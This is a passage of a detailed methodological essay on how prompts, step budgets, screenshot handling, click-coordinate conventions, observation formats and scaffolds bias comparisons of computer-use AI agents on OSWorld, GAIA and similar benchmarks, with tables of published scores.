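Clearer wording alone reduced Claude's lead over GPT-5 from almost 13 points to 5, and the revised plans reduced it to half a point. The first version of the plans had lowered Claude's score to 71.3 per cent. The researchers suspect that because Claude tends to solve tasks with code, the screenshots showed too little for the model comparing them to write useful feedback.

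An ordinary user wouldn't have the checking script to consult when writing instructions, but a person who found a request unclear could ask about it. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues approximated this with a simulated user who explained, after a failed attempt, how the result differed from what was wanted. With up to five retries, the three systems scored between 72.7 and 77.4 per cent, a much narrower range than the original 50.8 to 70.2. When they were told only that they had failed, they scored between 62.3 and 73.2. Some of the difference between models under a short prompt therefore comes from how well they infer what a vague request means, which is a useful skill but one that a person needs less when there is a colleague to ask.

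### Limits, notes and reply formats

A tester can also help or hinder a model without changing the advice it gets, most obviously through the step budget. The budget was 15 actions in *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), 50 turns in SCUBA and 200 steps in OpenAI's tests. In *ScopeAct* (2026), the same phone agent succeeded on 96.3 per cent of tasks with an extended budget and 81.0 per cent within the benchmark's official limit. Removing one of the agent's components lowered its success rate by 16 points under the extended budget but only 9 under the official one, so the limit also affects how useful a scaffold appears to be.

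Equal budgets don't necessarily allow equal amounts of work. Bedi and colleagues count each turn as one step, and GPT-5.4 often clicks and types in the same turn, so a model that sends one action at a time gets less done before the limit. A budget in dollars is unequal in a different way. With demonstrations and 50 turns, SCUBA's browser versions of Claude and Gemini both solved 46.2 per cent of tasks. When Dai and colleagues capped spending at 50 cents a task, Gemini solved 39.8 per cent and Claude 23.9 per cent.

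The reply format can help a model remember. Every reply in Bedi and colleagues' own harness must include a line listing new facts from the page, such as names, dates and codes, and the harness shows these facts to the model again in later turns. The model therefore has to take notes even if it wouldn't have thought to. The harness also warns the model when it repeats an action several times. AgentSynth's prompt calls for only thoughts and code, and its bare models often lost track of their work or repeated failed clicks. Even with the required notes, though, Bedi and colleagues found that agents often failed to write down important details.

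An accurate history can mislead a model if it lists actions without their results. SCUBA's desktop agents received their past actions and the latest screenshot. Claude tried to click the arrow button that adds an item to the selected list, but missed. The click stayed in its history, and on the next turn Claude treated the item as added and moved on to the next part of the task. Agent S2.5 also missed the button, but its separate check of each action caught the mistake. Including earlier screenshots in the history might have made the error easier to see, since the selected list looked the same before and after the click.

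But more history can also hurt performance. *OS-SPEAR* (2026) reports that irrelevant memories in the prompt made most agents significantly worse, while putting memories in the wrong order did little harm. On 23 pathology tasks in *OSWorld-Science* (2026), scores were lower with the last 15 screenshots than with the last ten. Keeping the full history may therefore hurt a model that is easily distracted, while keeping very little may hurt one that relies on its earlier work.

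### Equal wording, unequal preparation

A short common prompt has an advantage over a longer one because the tester doesn't have to choose advice or a plan that might help one model and hurt another. Every model gets the same information, and readers can easily see what it was.

But the models don't start with the same knowledge. Bedi and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 on 100 of their hospital tasks, using recordings of agents that had received step-by-step instructions. They then tested it on the remaining 35 tasks with only a task description. It solved 14 (40 per cent), compared with 6 (about 17 per cent) before training and 9 (about 26 per cent) for the best model without this training. With so few tasks, its lead over that model is uncertain. The trained model had the same short prompt as the others, but it had in effect already learned the instructions from the recordings.

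This advantage comes from practice with the tasks. The evidence that a model also depends on the prompt wording it saw in training is weaker. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) trained a command-line agent with a long prompt and then replaced the prompt with a single line. The agent's success rate fell only from 97.6 to 97.4 per cent, while the untrained model's fell from 61.7 to 58.0.

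The trained model had less room to show a change because its score was close to 100. Measured in log-odds, the falls were much more alike, at about 0.10 and 0.15. The trained model may not have been much more robust than the untrained one, but it clearly hadn't become dependent on the long prompt.

The form of the actions and replies may bias the comparison more than the wording does. Bedi and colleagues ran two models in their common harness and with the developers' own computer-use tools. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14.8 per cent of tasks in the common harness and 36.3 per cent with Anthropic's tools. GPT-5.4 rose from 5.9 to 26.7 per cent with OpenAI's tools. Kimi K2.5 scored 15.6 per cent in the common harness, where it looked as good as Claude.

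The developers' tools changed more than the reply format, so the format can't fully explain the low scores. Claude and GPT-5.4 each scored roughly 21 points lower in the common harness than with their developers' tools, so it put them at about the same disadvantage. The comparison with Kimi is doubtful because nobody knows how much Kimi would have gained from tools made for it.

Some testers avoid the problem by adapting the prompt to the model. *Just Do It!?* (2025) reprints a separate OSWorld prompt for an OpenAI model with its own set of actions, which a wrapper translates into pyautogui code. *MyPCBench* (2026) uses a different prompt for each family of models. Claude's prompt follows Anthropic's recommended layout and includes guidance on verification and keyboard shortcuts, while OpenAI's models get a short operator prompt. If only some models get such advice, the tester has removed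 a bias in format but introduced one in how much help each model receives.

A tester can explain the interface fully to each model in its own format, then give all of them the same working advice or none. Even then, a short prompt favours models that already know the software. That is fair if the aim is to measure what a model can do unaided, since knowledge stored in its weights is part of the model. But the result is a poor guide for a company that would give its agent a manual. For that company, the tester would need a second run with the same manual for every model.

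## Whether screenshots treat models alike

Two models with identical prompts may receive different pictures of the same screen. The harness alters the screenshot before it reaches the model, then translates the model's reply into a click. The right way to do both steps depends on the model, so a harness that handles every model the same way can work for one and misplace another's clicks.

### From the screen to a click

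The screenshot a harness captures may omit part of the screen. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) explains that some drop-down menus belong to the operating system, so a harness that captures only the browser's page area leaves them out. A model that needs one of these menus then appears to fail because the menu isn't in its screenshot.

Next, the harness may shrink the image to save money, or the model developer's servers may shrink it because it exceeds their limit. Shrinking it to 1280 by 720, a common choice, leaves 44 per cent of the pixels.

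The model takes in images as tokens, just as it does text. Roughly speaking, software cuts the picture into small patches and turns them into lists of numbers that the model processes alongside the words. A screenshot uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, according to Anthropic's current developer guide, *Computer use tool*. If a 1280 by 720 image uses 1,200, each token covers on average a square about 28 pixels wide, so a small checkbox fills only part of one.

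The model then writes a position. Claude models give it in pixels of the image they received, while Google's Gemini models use a grid of fixed size, whatever the dimensions of the screenshot. The grid runs from 0 to 999 according to Orgo's *gemini computer use*, and from 0 to 1000 according to Browserless, another company that explains Gemini to its customers. On this screen, the difference moves a click by less than two pixels.

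Finally, the harness converts the position back to the real screen. For a screen of width *W* and height *H*, and a reply on a scale of width *w* and height *h*:

*x*<sub>screen</sub> = *x*<sub>reply</sub> × *W*/*w*

*y*<sub>screen</sub> = *y*<sub>reply</sub> × *H*/*h*

With the shrunken image, both factors are 1.5. A reply of (640, 360) therefore means (960, 540), the centre of the screen. A harness that omits the conversion clicks at (640, 360), which is 320 pixels too far left and 180 too high. On a 0 to 1000 scale, the centre is (500, 500), and the factors are 1.92 across and 1.08 down.

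### Whose miss was it?

AgentSynth's bare models often missed their targets, and a success rate looks the same whether the model or the harness caused the misses. The pattern of the misses is more informative. A harness that omits the conversion in this example always clicks short of the target by a third of the target's distance from the top left corner. For a button at (60, 30), the click is off by 20 pixels horizontally and 10 vertically and may still hit, but for one at (1800, 900), it is off by 600 and 300. Such a harness might open the File menu but miss every OK button in the lower right, and the model's grounding would look patchy.

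Swapped coordinates are harder to spot. The blogger andersonbcdefg writes in *computer use evals are a mess* that Google trained Gemini to give the vertical position before the horizontal one. Gemini then gives the slide thumbnail at pixel (120, 610), about (63, 565) on the grid, as (565, 63). A harness that expects the horizontal position first will click near the top of the screen, at about (1085, 68). The two orders agree at the exact centre, so a tester who tries only one click there won't notice the error. Google's computer-use tool avoids the problem by labelling the numbers *x* and *y*, but a general harness that asks for a plain pair gets no labels.

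Anthropic advises developers to check the model's clicks by drawing them on the screenshots. If the clicks all fall to one side, the most likely cause is a mismatch between the image and the screen. If they narrowly miss a tiny target, the image may have lost detail. A click on a different button may come from an unclear instruction or from two buttons that look alike. Near misses are ambiguous because a model with poor aim would also produce them.

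Anthropic's own servers used to cause some of these failures. With earlier versions of its computer-use tool, they shrank oversized images without warning, and the company describes the resulting mismatch as the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolution. The August 2026 version rejects oversized images with an error. This is much better for benchmarking, because testers will notice a rejected request at once but might blame the model for a misplaced click.

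Some models also no longer need to know the screen's size. AgentSynth's prompt doesn't give it, but Anthropic's first computer-use tool included the resolution in its built-in instructions, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced in 2024. The current tool has no setting for the display's dimensions, because every position refers to the image itself. OpenAI likewise tells GPT-6 Astra, in an example for developers, to use "screenshot coordinates" with pyautogui. Simular's *ScreenshotCoordinateType* lets developers choose between pixels and a fixed range, which is sensible for a harness that runs several models.

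### A clicking test with two prompts

The blog post by andersonbcdefg shows how much a model's clicking score can depend on what the tester asks for. Showdown Clicks is a set of around 500 screenshots, each with an instruction and a box around the right target. A click inside the box counts as correct. General Agents, the company that made the test, published a score of 20 per cent for the largest Qwen2.5-VL model, with 72 billion parameters. The blogger ran the 3-billion-parameter version and got about 50 per cent.

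General Agents had offered the model a long list of actions, including scrolling, dragging and waiting. The blogger's short prompt allowed only clicking, stated the image size and asked for the position in XML, a format that wraps the numbers in named tags. The blogger made these three changes together, so the gain can't be credited to the image size alone. The blogger thinks XML worked much better than a plain "(x, y)" and included the size only in case it helped.

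The two scores also come from models of different sizes. The comparison is cleaner on OSWorld-G, another test of grounding, where the 3-billion-parameter model scored 43 per cent with the blogger's setup against a published 27. Restricting the model to clicks is reasonable in a clicking test, but a computer-use agent has to decide on every turn whether to click. The rerun shows that the published scores understated how well Qwen could find things on a screen, but not that it would have finished more tasks.

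### One resolution for every model

A tester might hope to treat models alike by sending all of them the same image file. The developers' own advice suggests that no single size would do this:

| Models | Largest image | Does 1920 by 1080 fit? | Suggested size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 family | 1.15 million pixels, 1568 on the long side | No | 1280 by 720 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.75 million pixels, 2576 on the long side | Yes | 1920 by 1080 |
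| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and later | 10.24 million pixels | Yes | Full size |

The Claude figures come from Anthropic's May 2026 advice, and the others come from OpenAI's *Computer use*. OpenAI says full-size images improve click accuracy, and 1440 by 900 and 1600 by 900 also work well for developers who need to save tokens.

A 1920 by 1080 screenshot has 2.07 million pixels, so it must shrink to about 1430 by 804 to fit the 4.6 family's limit. Sending every model the full image would give Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's models detail they can use, while the older Claude models would have to choose where to click from a degraded copy. Sending every model a 1280 by 720 image would avoid that problem but put Opus 4.7 at a disadvantage, since Anthropic reports a "meaningful quality lift" for it at the larger size. Neither company publishes figures with this advice, so the size of the bias is less clear than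 its direction.

The loss matters most for small targets. In Anthropic's example, a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3840 by 2160 display is only about 5 pixels wide after the image is shrunk to 1280 by 720. Anthropic tried cutting screenshots into tiles and drawing a coordinate grid over them, but neither helped consistently. It recommends a zoom action instead, which lets the model request an enlarged view of part of the screen. People lean towards a monitor for the same reason, so it seems harsh to count zooming as outside help. But zoom was off by default in the previous version of the tool and is on in the new one, so two testers could both use Anthropic's native tool and still give the same model different chances of hitting a checkbox.

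Anthropic finds that Claude clicks more accurately when the instruction comes before the screenshot. A test harness that puts the screenshot first for every model would therefore make Claude less accurate, and the tester would have no reason to suspect it.

### The price of old screenshots

Keeping more screenshots in a request can mean lowering their resolution. Anthropic applies a stricter size limit to each image when a request to Claude contains more than 20 images. A harness that keeps the whole history of a 50-turn task may therefore have to send smaller screenshots, including the current one, which the model has to click on.

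With Claude Opus 5.5 and several other recent models, removing an earlier screenshot also invalidates all the private reasoning that came after it. The OSWorld paper's rule of keeping only the latest few turns would therefore remove these models' stored reasoning along with the pictures, if the harness was resending that reasoning. Zhou and colleagues' test of image history in CUA-Lite used one small Qwen model, so it couldn't have revealed this problem.

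### Four views of the same desktop

The OSWorld paper of 2024 compared the main ways of showing a computer to a model. Xie and colleagues gave models the same 369 tasks with four kinds of observation:

- **Screenshot:** the full 1920 by 1080 image and nothing else.
- **Accessibility tree:** a text table of the elements on the screen, with each one's type, name, text, position and size. The raw tree can run to millions of tokens, so the researchers filtered it heavily.
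- **Both:** the plain image together with the table.
- **Set-of-Mark:** the image with a numbered box around each element from the filtered tree, and a list of their names. The model replies with a number, and the harness looks up the position.

These are the shares of tasks solved. In the tree column, the first and fourth rows show the text models GPT-4 and Gemini Pro:

| Model | Screenshot (%) | Tree (%) | Both (%) | Set-of-Mark (%) |
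|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 5.3 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.0 | 11.4 | 11.2 | 4.6 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 7.8 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 5.8 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4 | not tested | 4.4 | 6.7 |

Adding the accessibility tree to screenshots more than doubled the scores of both GPT models, while Gemini Pro Vision did best with screenshots alone. Claude 3 Opus solved fewer than half as many tasks as GPT-4o from plain screenshots, but more than GPT-4o when the screenshots had numbered tags. Some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance, but with 369 tasks, chance is unlikely to explain both Claude's gain of 4 percentage points from tags and Gemini Pro Vision's loss of nearly 5.

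The screenshot scores are weaker evidence than they look, because 30 of the 369 tasks are impossible and the correct answer to those is FAIL. A script that replied FAIL to every task without looking at the screen would have scored 8.1 per cent, more than any model scored from screenshots. Xie and colleagues noticed that Gemini Pro tended to give up easily when working from screenshots, which earned it undeserved points on the impossible tasks. Its narrow lead may have come from giving up more often rather than from reading the screen better.

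### Smaller pictures and longer histories

Xie and colleagues also tested resolution, using GPT-4V on a tenth of the tasks. With plain screenshots, success rose with the size of the image. But the model still had to give positions on the original 1920 by 1080 scale. At 40 per cent of full size, it received a 768 by 432 image with its centre at (384, 216). If it gave that position to click the centre, it would have clicked 576 pixels too far left and 324 too high. The test therefore can't show whether success fell on smaller images because the model could make out less detail or because it failed to convert positions to the original scale.

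The numbered tags remove that confusion because the model only has to name a number. With tags, GPT-4V did better at 768 by 432 than at full size and got noticeably worse only when the researchers halved the image again. This suggests that conversion caused part of the decline with plain screenshots, but the test used only a tenth of the benchmark, about 37 tasks, so one or two successes would move the score by several points.

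Longer histories helped GPT-4V when they included the tags and their text lists, but brought no gain with plain screenshots. The researchers concluded that models of the time were better at using earlier text than earlier images.

### What newer models gain or lose

The clearest change since 2024 is that models no longer need the accessibility tree to do well. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0 per cent on OSWorld-Verified without it, while the best screenshot-only score in the original OSWorld paper was below 6 per cent. These scores come from different models on different editions of the benchmark, and they don't show how many more tasks Fable 5 would solve with the tree.

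In Dai and colleagues' 2025 Salesforce tests, when the prompt contained only the request, Claude 4 Sonnet did better in the browser, where it could choose buttons by number, than on the desktop, where it had to give their positions. The advantage disappeared when the prompt included demonstrations. The two harnesses also differed in other ways.

Developers now train models for more than one kind of observation. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.4 to move between screenshots and short programs that inspect a web page's structure. Anthropic offers a separate browser tool that reads and acts on the page itself. A screenshot-only test therefore leaves out a skill that developers trained for. Giving every model a text description instead may not be fairer, since one model may have been trained on web page structure and another on accessibility trees or pixels alone.

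*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark that runs web tasks on OSWorld machines, accounts for differences between models by giving them different views of the screen. General models receive a screenshot with small red numbered tags, the web address and a list of the tagged controls. The list names only the controls, so these models still have to read emails and records from the screenshot. Two models trained to act on pixels, OpenCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, receive the plain screenshot and reply in their own format.

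To check whether this affected their main result, the researchers ran Qwen3.8-27B with and without tags. They measured how much less often the model made a harmful booking when the user stated the danger than when it had to piece the danger together from several screens. The difference was 53.6 points with tags and 55.3 without. This is reassuring about the safety finding, but it doesn't show whether tags affect success at ordinary tasks. The difference between the two rates of harm could stay the same even if the model completed more or fewer of those tasks.

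### What each view gives away

The accessibility tree gives the model exact positions and error-free text. In the slide task, a good tree would list the thumbnails for slides 9 and 10 with their coordinates, which the model could copy into its click. This removes most of the grounding that a screenshot test requires. The tree also names buttons that show only a small icon.

A text table of a program's controls leaves out much of what a person would notice at a glance, such as that a photograph is too dark or that two boxes on a slide overlap. Its quality also depends on how well each program's developers described the controls. Two equally skilled models may therefore score differently just because one relies more on text and the tested programs happen to have good labels.

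Set-of-Mark keeps the screenshot but marks which elements the model can act on and where each one begins and ends, so the model no longer has to work out click coordinates. But it can choose only elements the harness has tagged. If the filter drops an element by mistake, the model may see it but be unable to click it. Xie and colleagues add that some tasks, such as dragging to a particular place in an image, need a precise point rather than an element. In a spreadsheet, hundreds of tags may clutter the screen, which they suspect is why GPT-4V did no better with tags than with the plain screenshot and accessibility tree.

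A plain screenshot gives a model the least help, but it leaves out anything below the edge of a window, and shrinking the image may make small text unreadable. A ranking that mixes these views compares models on different tests. *Agent S* (2024) describes the first in the series of scaffolds that led to Agent S3. That scaffold used both the screenshot and the accessibility tree, so the paper compares it only with OSWorld results that used both. The inputs still differed, because the scaffold added text to the tree that a separate program had read from the image, and the baseline didn't have this text.

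### When the marker changes the ranking

The appearance of the numbered tags may also affect the results. In *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on photographs with marked points. In one task, the model had to say which of two points was closer to the camera. In the other, it had to match a point on an object in one photograph with the same part of an object in a second photograph. The researchers kept the photographs and questions the same and drew the markers in 16 alternative styles.

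InternVL3-8B ranked fourth on the depth questions of BLINK, a widely used test of visual perception, when the images were marked with the usual small red circles. It fell to eighth with squares, and its accuracy dropped from 76.5 to 63.5 per cent. It rose to third with larger lettering, above the much bigger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Feng and colleagues chose these extreme examples to show how someone could manipulate a ranking. The percentages are consistent with a set of 85 questions, which would make the fall to eighth place a difference of 11 questions and the rise to third place a difference of one. They also drew random sets of 100 questions from a larger collection, and the rankings changed considerably even with the same markers.

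The researchers compared marker styles on identical questions and built much larger test sets to separate the two causes. For every model, at least one style still changed accuracy by more than chance would explain. Size and label position generally mattered more than shape or colour, and no style was best for all the models. In one case, switching from red to blue markers moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from behind Llama 4 Scout to first place.

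Set-of-Mark tags are also markers, and their designer has to choose a size, a colour and a place for the number. The study gives good reason to doubt that any one design is neutral. It doesn't show how large the effect is on a desktop, because judging depth in a photograph is very different from choosing a button, and a model that can't read a tag may still find the button's name in the accompanying list. A tester could measure the effect on a particular benchmark by running a sample of its tasks with two or three tag designs. Feng and colleagues recommend averaging over several styles and publishing the clean images with the marker positions so that others can redraw the markers.

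JPEG, a format that makes image files smaller by discarding fine detail, caused a similar problem. Different compression settings, nearly all with effects invisible to a person, changed how the models ranked on the depth questions but barely affected a more knowledge-based test. Anthropic accepts screenshots as JPEG or as PNG, which discards nothing. Two laboratories could use the same model, prompt and screen size and still send different images, so PNG is the safer choice for a benchmark.

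### Is the picture alone the fairest test?

Many benchmark authors prefer plain screenshots because people work from the screen. Xie and colleagues called screenshots alone the "ultimate configuration in the long run", even though this setup gave their lowest scores. Screenshots don't depend on support from a program's developers, so they also work on an old accounting package with no usable accessibility tree. They work, too, when the model can view a computer only through an external screen.

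Working from screenshots only loosely resembles how people use computers. A person watches the pointer move and sees a menu open, while a model gets a still picture afterward, which may have been shrunk. Some people don't use the picture at all. Accessibility trees exist because blind users operate computers through software that reads the elements aloud, so a model that reads the tree is using a computer in a way that many people do.

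A shared screen doesn't make the conditions neutral either. Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks on which GPT-4V, using tags, succeeded about half the time, then moved the windows, shrank them or cluttered the screen with other programs. Success fell by roughly 60 to 80 per cent. Some decline was likely on any rerun, since they had picked tasks the model was relatively good at, but a drop that large was not. The scores therefore depended partly on how the windows were arranged, whereas a person would simply have moved a window out of the way.

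Screenshots are the right observation for testing a claim that a model can operate any program through its screen, because other views supply some of the information the model would otherwise have to work out from the screen. But a fair comparison requires the same screen and the same visible information for every model, and an identical image file doesn't guarantee either. Each model should get the screenshot at a size it can handle and reply in the coordinates it was trained to use. Before the first task, the tester should try a few clicks near the corners to check that those coordinates are converted correctly to screen positions. If a model then misses the Save button, the error is much more likely to come from the model than from the test setup.

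## Whether scaffolding changes the rankings, and whether its effect fades

Bare scores that understate models' abilities can still rank the models correctly. Suppose model A completes 40 per cent of a benchmark's tasks in the minimal loop and model B completes 30 per cent. If a scaffold adds 15 points to both, A still leads by 10, and a company that chose A on its bare score chose the better model. If the scaffold adds 5 points to A and 20 to B, B leads by 5 and the company should have chosen B.

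Comparisons between tasks likewise require only that the tasks stay in the same order when the scaffold changes. Claims about what models can't do, when based on bare scores, depend on the scores themselves. If a scaffold raises every model's score by 15 points, the ranking stays the same, but the bare scores understate what the models can do by 15 points.

Hardly anyone disputes that scaffolds can raise scores, as Agent S3 did on AgentSynth's tasks. It is less clear whether they also change the rankings of models or tasks, and whether the gain in scores shrinks as models get stronger. If it shrinks, bare models' scores will become better estimates of ability even if the tests stay the same.

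### Five models in three scaffolds

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tests both questions most directly, though not on desktop tasks. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant, which the system answers by searching the web, reading attached files and running code. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 of these questions, with three attempts at each. Before collecting the data, Starace publicly registered predictions, including that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold.

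The three scaffolds were:

- ReAct, the standard loop in which one model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. It is the closest of the three to a minimal loop.
- A team of three roles. A planner lists the next steps, an actor carries them out with tools, and a rater accepts the answer or sends it back.
- A planner followed by an executor. The model first writes a plan without any tools, then receives that plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out.

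The same model filled every role. These are the shares of correct answers on the 86 harder questions, known as Level 2:

| Model | ReAct (%) | Planner, actor, rater (%) | Planner, then executor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 (83.7) | 65.5 (82.4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 (74.4) | 59.7 (71.0) |
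| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 (50.7) | 22.5 (24.5) |

Across the study, 314 Claude runs failed because Anthropic's servers had begun returning an error code that the company's own software development kit didn't recognise. The main numbers count these runs as wrong answers, while the numbers in brackets leave them out.

The prediction failed. With the spoiled runs left out, the gap between the best and worst scaffold on Level 2 was 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus, the strongest Claude model. With those runs counted as wrong, Haiku had the largest gap, at 20 points, but Gemini came next at 17 and Opus at 14, so the gap still didn't shrink steadily with ability. It shrank as expected only on the easier Level 1 questions, where, without the spoiled runs, it fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus.

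The 28-point figure is probably too high. The fault occurred when the testing software had removed earlier web addresses from a conversation. This happens in long runs, which tend to come from hard questions, so leaving them out makes the two planning scaffolds look better than they were. ReAct also had a web browser instead of the search tool and no text editor, so its scores reflect its tools as well as its loop.

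The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, which makes them the better comparison. Moving from the three-role team to the planner and executor raised Gemini's score by 11 points and lowered Haiku's by 20, and neither change is likely to be due to chance. This is good evidence that a scaffold can help one model and hurt another. Yet Haiku came last in all three columns. A scaffold can affect models very differently without changing their ranking if their scores are far enough apart to begin with.

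The order did change near the top. GPT-5.5 led with ReAct and with the three-role team, and Gemini led with the planner and executor. If we leave out the spoiled runs, Opus leads with the team, and each scaffold has a different winner. These leads are between 4 and 7 points on 86 questions, and the 95 per cent ranges overlap, so these changes are suggestive at best. Someone choosing between GPT-5.5 and Gemini would still be unwise to rely on one scaffold's results.

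Starace also gives a 95 per cent range for each model's gap between its best and worst scaffold. These ranges all lie above zero, as they must, because a maximum minus a minimum is never negative. For GPT-5.5, no two scaffolds differed by more than chance could explain, so its 6-point gap on Level 2 may not be real.

### When a level stops being harder

The harness also affects how much harder one level of a benchmark appears than another, which matters when only one harness is used to show that tasks get harder. With ReAct, Opus answered 83.0 per cent of Level 1 questions and 55.8 per cent of Level 2 questions, a fall of 27 points. With the three-role team, its score fell by only 6 points, from 76.1 to 69.8 per cent, or rose by 3 points, from 80.7 to 83.7 per cent, when the spoiled runs are excluded.

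The effect is smaller for other models. GPT-5.5 lost 5 points between the levels with ReAct and 6 with the team. Testing only GPT-5.5 would have shown a small, stable difference in difficulty, while testing only Opus with ReAct would have shown a large one, most of which disappears with a different harness.

Starace switched off private reasoning for all five models to keep costs down, although the registered plan had it on. This limits what the study can show about fading effects, because a scaffold that asks for a written plan may well help more when the model can't plan in private first, and most people who use these models for hard questions leave reasoning on. But the gains didn't come from extra work. On Level 2, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, against about 9 for the team and 6 for the planner and executor. It also produced the most text.

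### How a scaffold can matter a lot and explain very little

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They tested three models in two scaffolds on eight kinds of scientific work, from molecular simulation to identifying unknown ions in a solution, in more than 25,000 runs.

They also gave each model separate quiz questions to estimate its knowledge and reasoning ability in each field, then fitted a statistical model that predicted success from these estimates, the task and the scaffold. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variance, the scope of the task for 30.1 per cent and the scaffold for 1.5 per cent. They conclude that better scaffolds alone won't fix how these systems reason.

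The share of variance attributed to scaffolds depends on how much the tested scaffolds and models differ. The two scaffolds, ReAct and structured tool calling, were similar in that both run a single loop, while the models ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5. With similar scaffolds and very different models, the scaffold's share will be small almost regardless of what a better scaffold could do.

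Starace's table makes this easy to check. Each of its 15 scores can be split into parts:

score = overall average + effect of the model + effect of the scaffold + fit between the two

Squaring each part and adding it up over the table shows how much of the variation it accounts for. With the spoiled runs counted as wrong, the model accounts for 89 per cent, the fit for 7 per cent and the scaffold for only 4 per cent, even though changing the scaffold moved one model's score by 20 points in the same table. Leaving out Haiku, which is much weaker than the other models, raises the scaffold's share from 4 to 17 per cent with the same scaffolds.

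So the two studies don't really conflict. Differences between models are usually larger than differences between scaffolds, so a bare test will rank a strong model and a weak one in the same order as nearly any harness would. It is much less reliable for models that are close in ability, which are the ones buyers and developers most often need to compare.

Ríos-García and colleagues also gave the model far more help by copying steps from an earlier successful run into its conversation and letting it continue from there. In routine work, such as training a machine-learning model to predict a material's properties, one or two copied steps were enough to beat the usual score. In identifying ions or determining a molecule's structure, the model improved only when it received nearly the whole successful run. Help with procedure seems to improve results much more when the model almost knows what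 to do than when it has to form and test an idea of its own.

Starace cites two larger studies that also found limited effects. Franck Ndzomga examined 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Changing the scaffold made absolute scores harder to predict but left the rank order stable. David Gringras ran over 62,000 safety tests on six models and found that scaffolds made little difference when the question format stayed the same.

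The questions in GAIA and the scientific tasks didn't require a model to find a button in a screenshot and click it. Desktop tasks do, and a scaffold can take over that work, so scaffolding could have larger effects there or affect different models.

### OSWorld 2.0

The longest desktop tasks with published results for several current models come from OSWorld 2.0, which XLANG Lab and its collaborators released in June 2026. Its 108 tasks involve an average of between two and three programs or web services each. To file an expense claim in one task, the system has to read the company's guide, collect receipts from an inbox and charges from a bank's website, find the employee's details in an old report, and enter everything in an outdated web form. A new email may arrive partway through and change what the claim should contain.

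A checking program awards partial credit for about 27 checkpoints per task. The binary score counts only the tasks that a system finishes completely.

All the models worked from screenshots with a budget of 500 steps. Claude models used Anthropic's computer-use tool, while the others wrote pyautogui code. The researchers also compared single actions, where the model sees a new screenshot after every click or keystroke, with batched actions, where it can send several in one step. For example, a batch might click a field, type an amount and press Tab. GPT-5.5 always batches its actions, so it has no single-action result.

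| Model | Actions | Fully completed (%) | Partial score (%) | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Batched | 20.6 | 54.8 | 103 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Single | 18.5 | 49.3 | 191 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Batched | 18.2 | 48.9 | 161 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Single | 13.9 | 49.1 | 318 |
| GPT-5.5 | Batched | 13.0 | 49.5 | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single | 8.3 | 41.5 | 253 |
| MiniMax M3 | Single | 4.6 | 22.3 | 327 |
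| Kimi K2.6 | Single | 4.6 | 22.1 | 179 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | Single | 2.8 | 21.5 | 174 |

These were the best results in June, and GPT-6 Astra has since scored well above them on a later version of the tasks.

Batching raised the number of completed tasks by about five for Opus 4.7 and two for Opus 4.8. These numbers are too small to support the idea that stronger models gain less, though the difference is in that direction. Even if batching added five completed tasks for Opus 4.7 and lost none, chance alone would produce a five-to-zero split, in one direction or the other, about one time in sixteen. The partial scores show the opposite pattern, with no gain for Opus 4.7 and a gain of 5.5 points for Opus 4.8.

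Batching changes the order of the models by partial score. GPT-5.5 is narrowly ahead of both Claude models when all three act one step at a time, but 5 points behind Opus 4.8 when all three can batch. A harness that allowed batching only for the models that do it by default would have put GPT-5.5 first.

The step budget makes a much bigger difference. With a budget of 150 steps, Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists partial scores of 46.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 with batched actions and 20.3 per cent for Opus 4.7 with single actions. With 500 steps, they score 49.5 and 49.1 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 26 points to less than one. GPT-5.5 needs an average of 95 steps per task, so a limit of 150 seldom stops it, while Opus 4.7 needs 318 with single actions.

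This is the clearest case in computer use of a uniform rule favoring some models over others, and it can arise even in the minimal loop. A tester could avoid the problem by limiting the cost or the number of individual actions, although GPT-5.5 would still have an advantage on cost, at about \$26 a task compared with \$36 for Opus 4.7.

### A year of results on OSWorld-Verified

The older benchmark has a longer public record. XLANG Lab's leaderboard for OSWorld-Verified tracks general models, specialised models and agentic frameworks over a year.

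The next table takes the best result of each type up to five dates from Yutori's copy of the board. For general and specialised models, it includes only entries without an extra channel for code or text. The last column is the framework's lead over the general model as a share of the tasks the general model failed:

| Up to | General (%) | Specialised (%) | Framework (%) | Framework's lead (points) | Share of failures removed (%) |
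|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | 43.9 | 34.8 | 60.8 | 16.9 | 30 |
| 31 October 2025 | 62.9 | 53.9 | 69.9 | 7.0 | 19 |
| 31 January 2026 | 63.3 | 53.9 | 72.6 | 9.3 | 25 |
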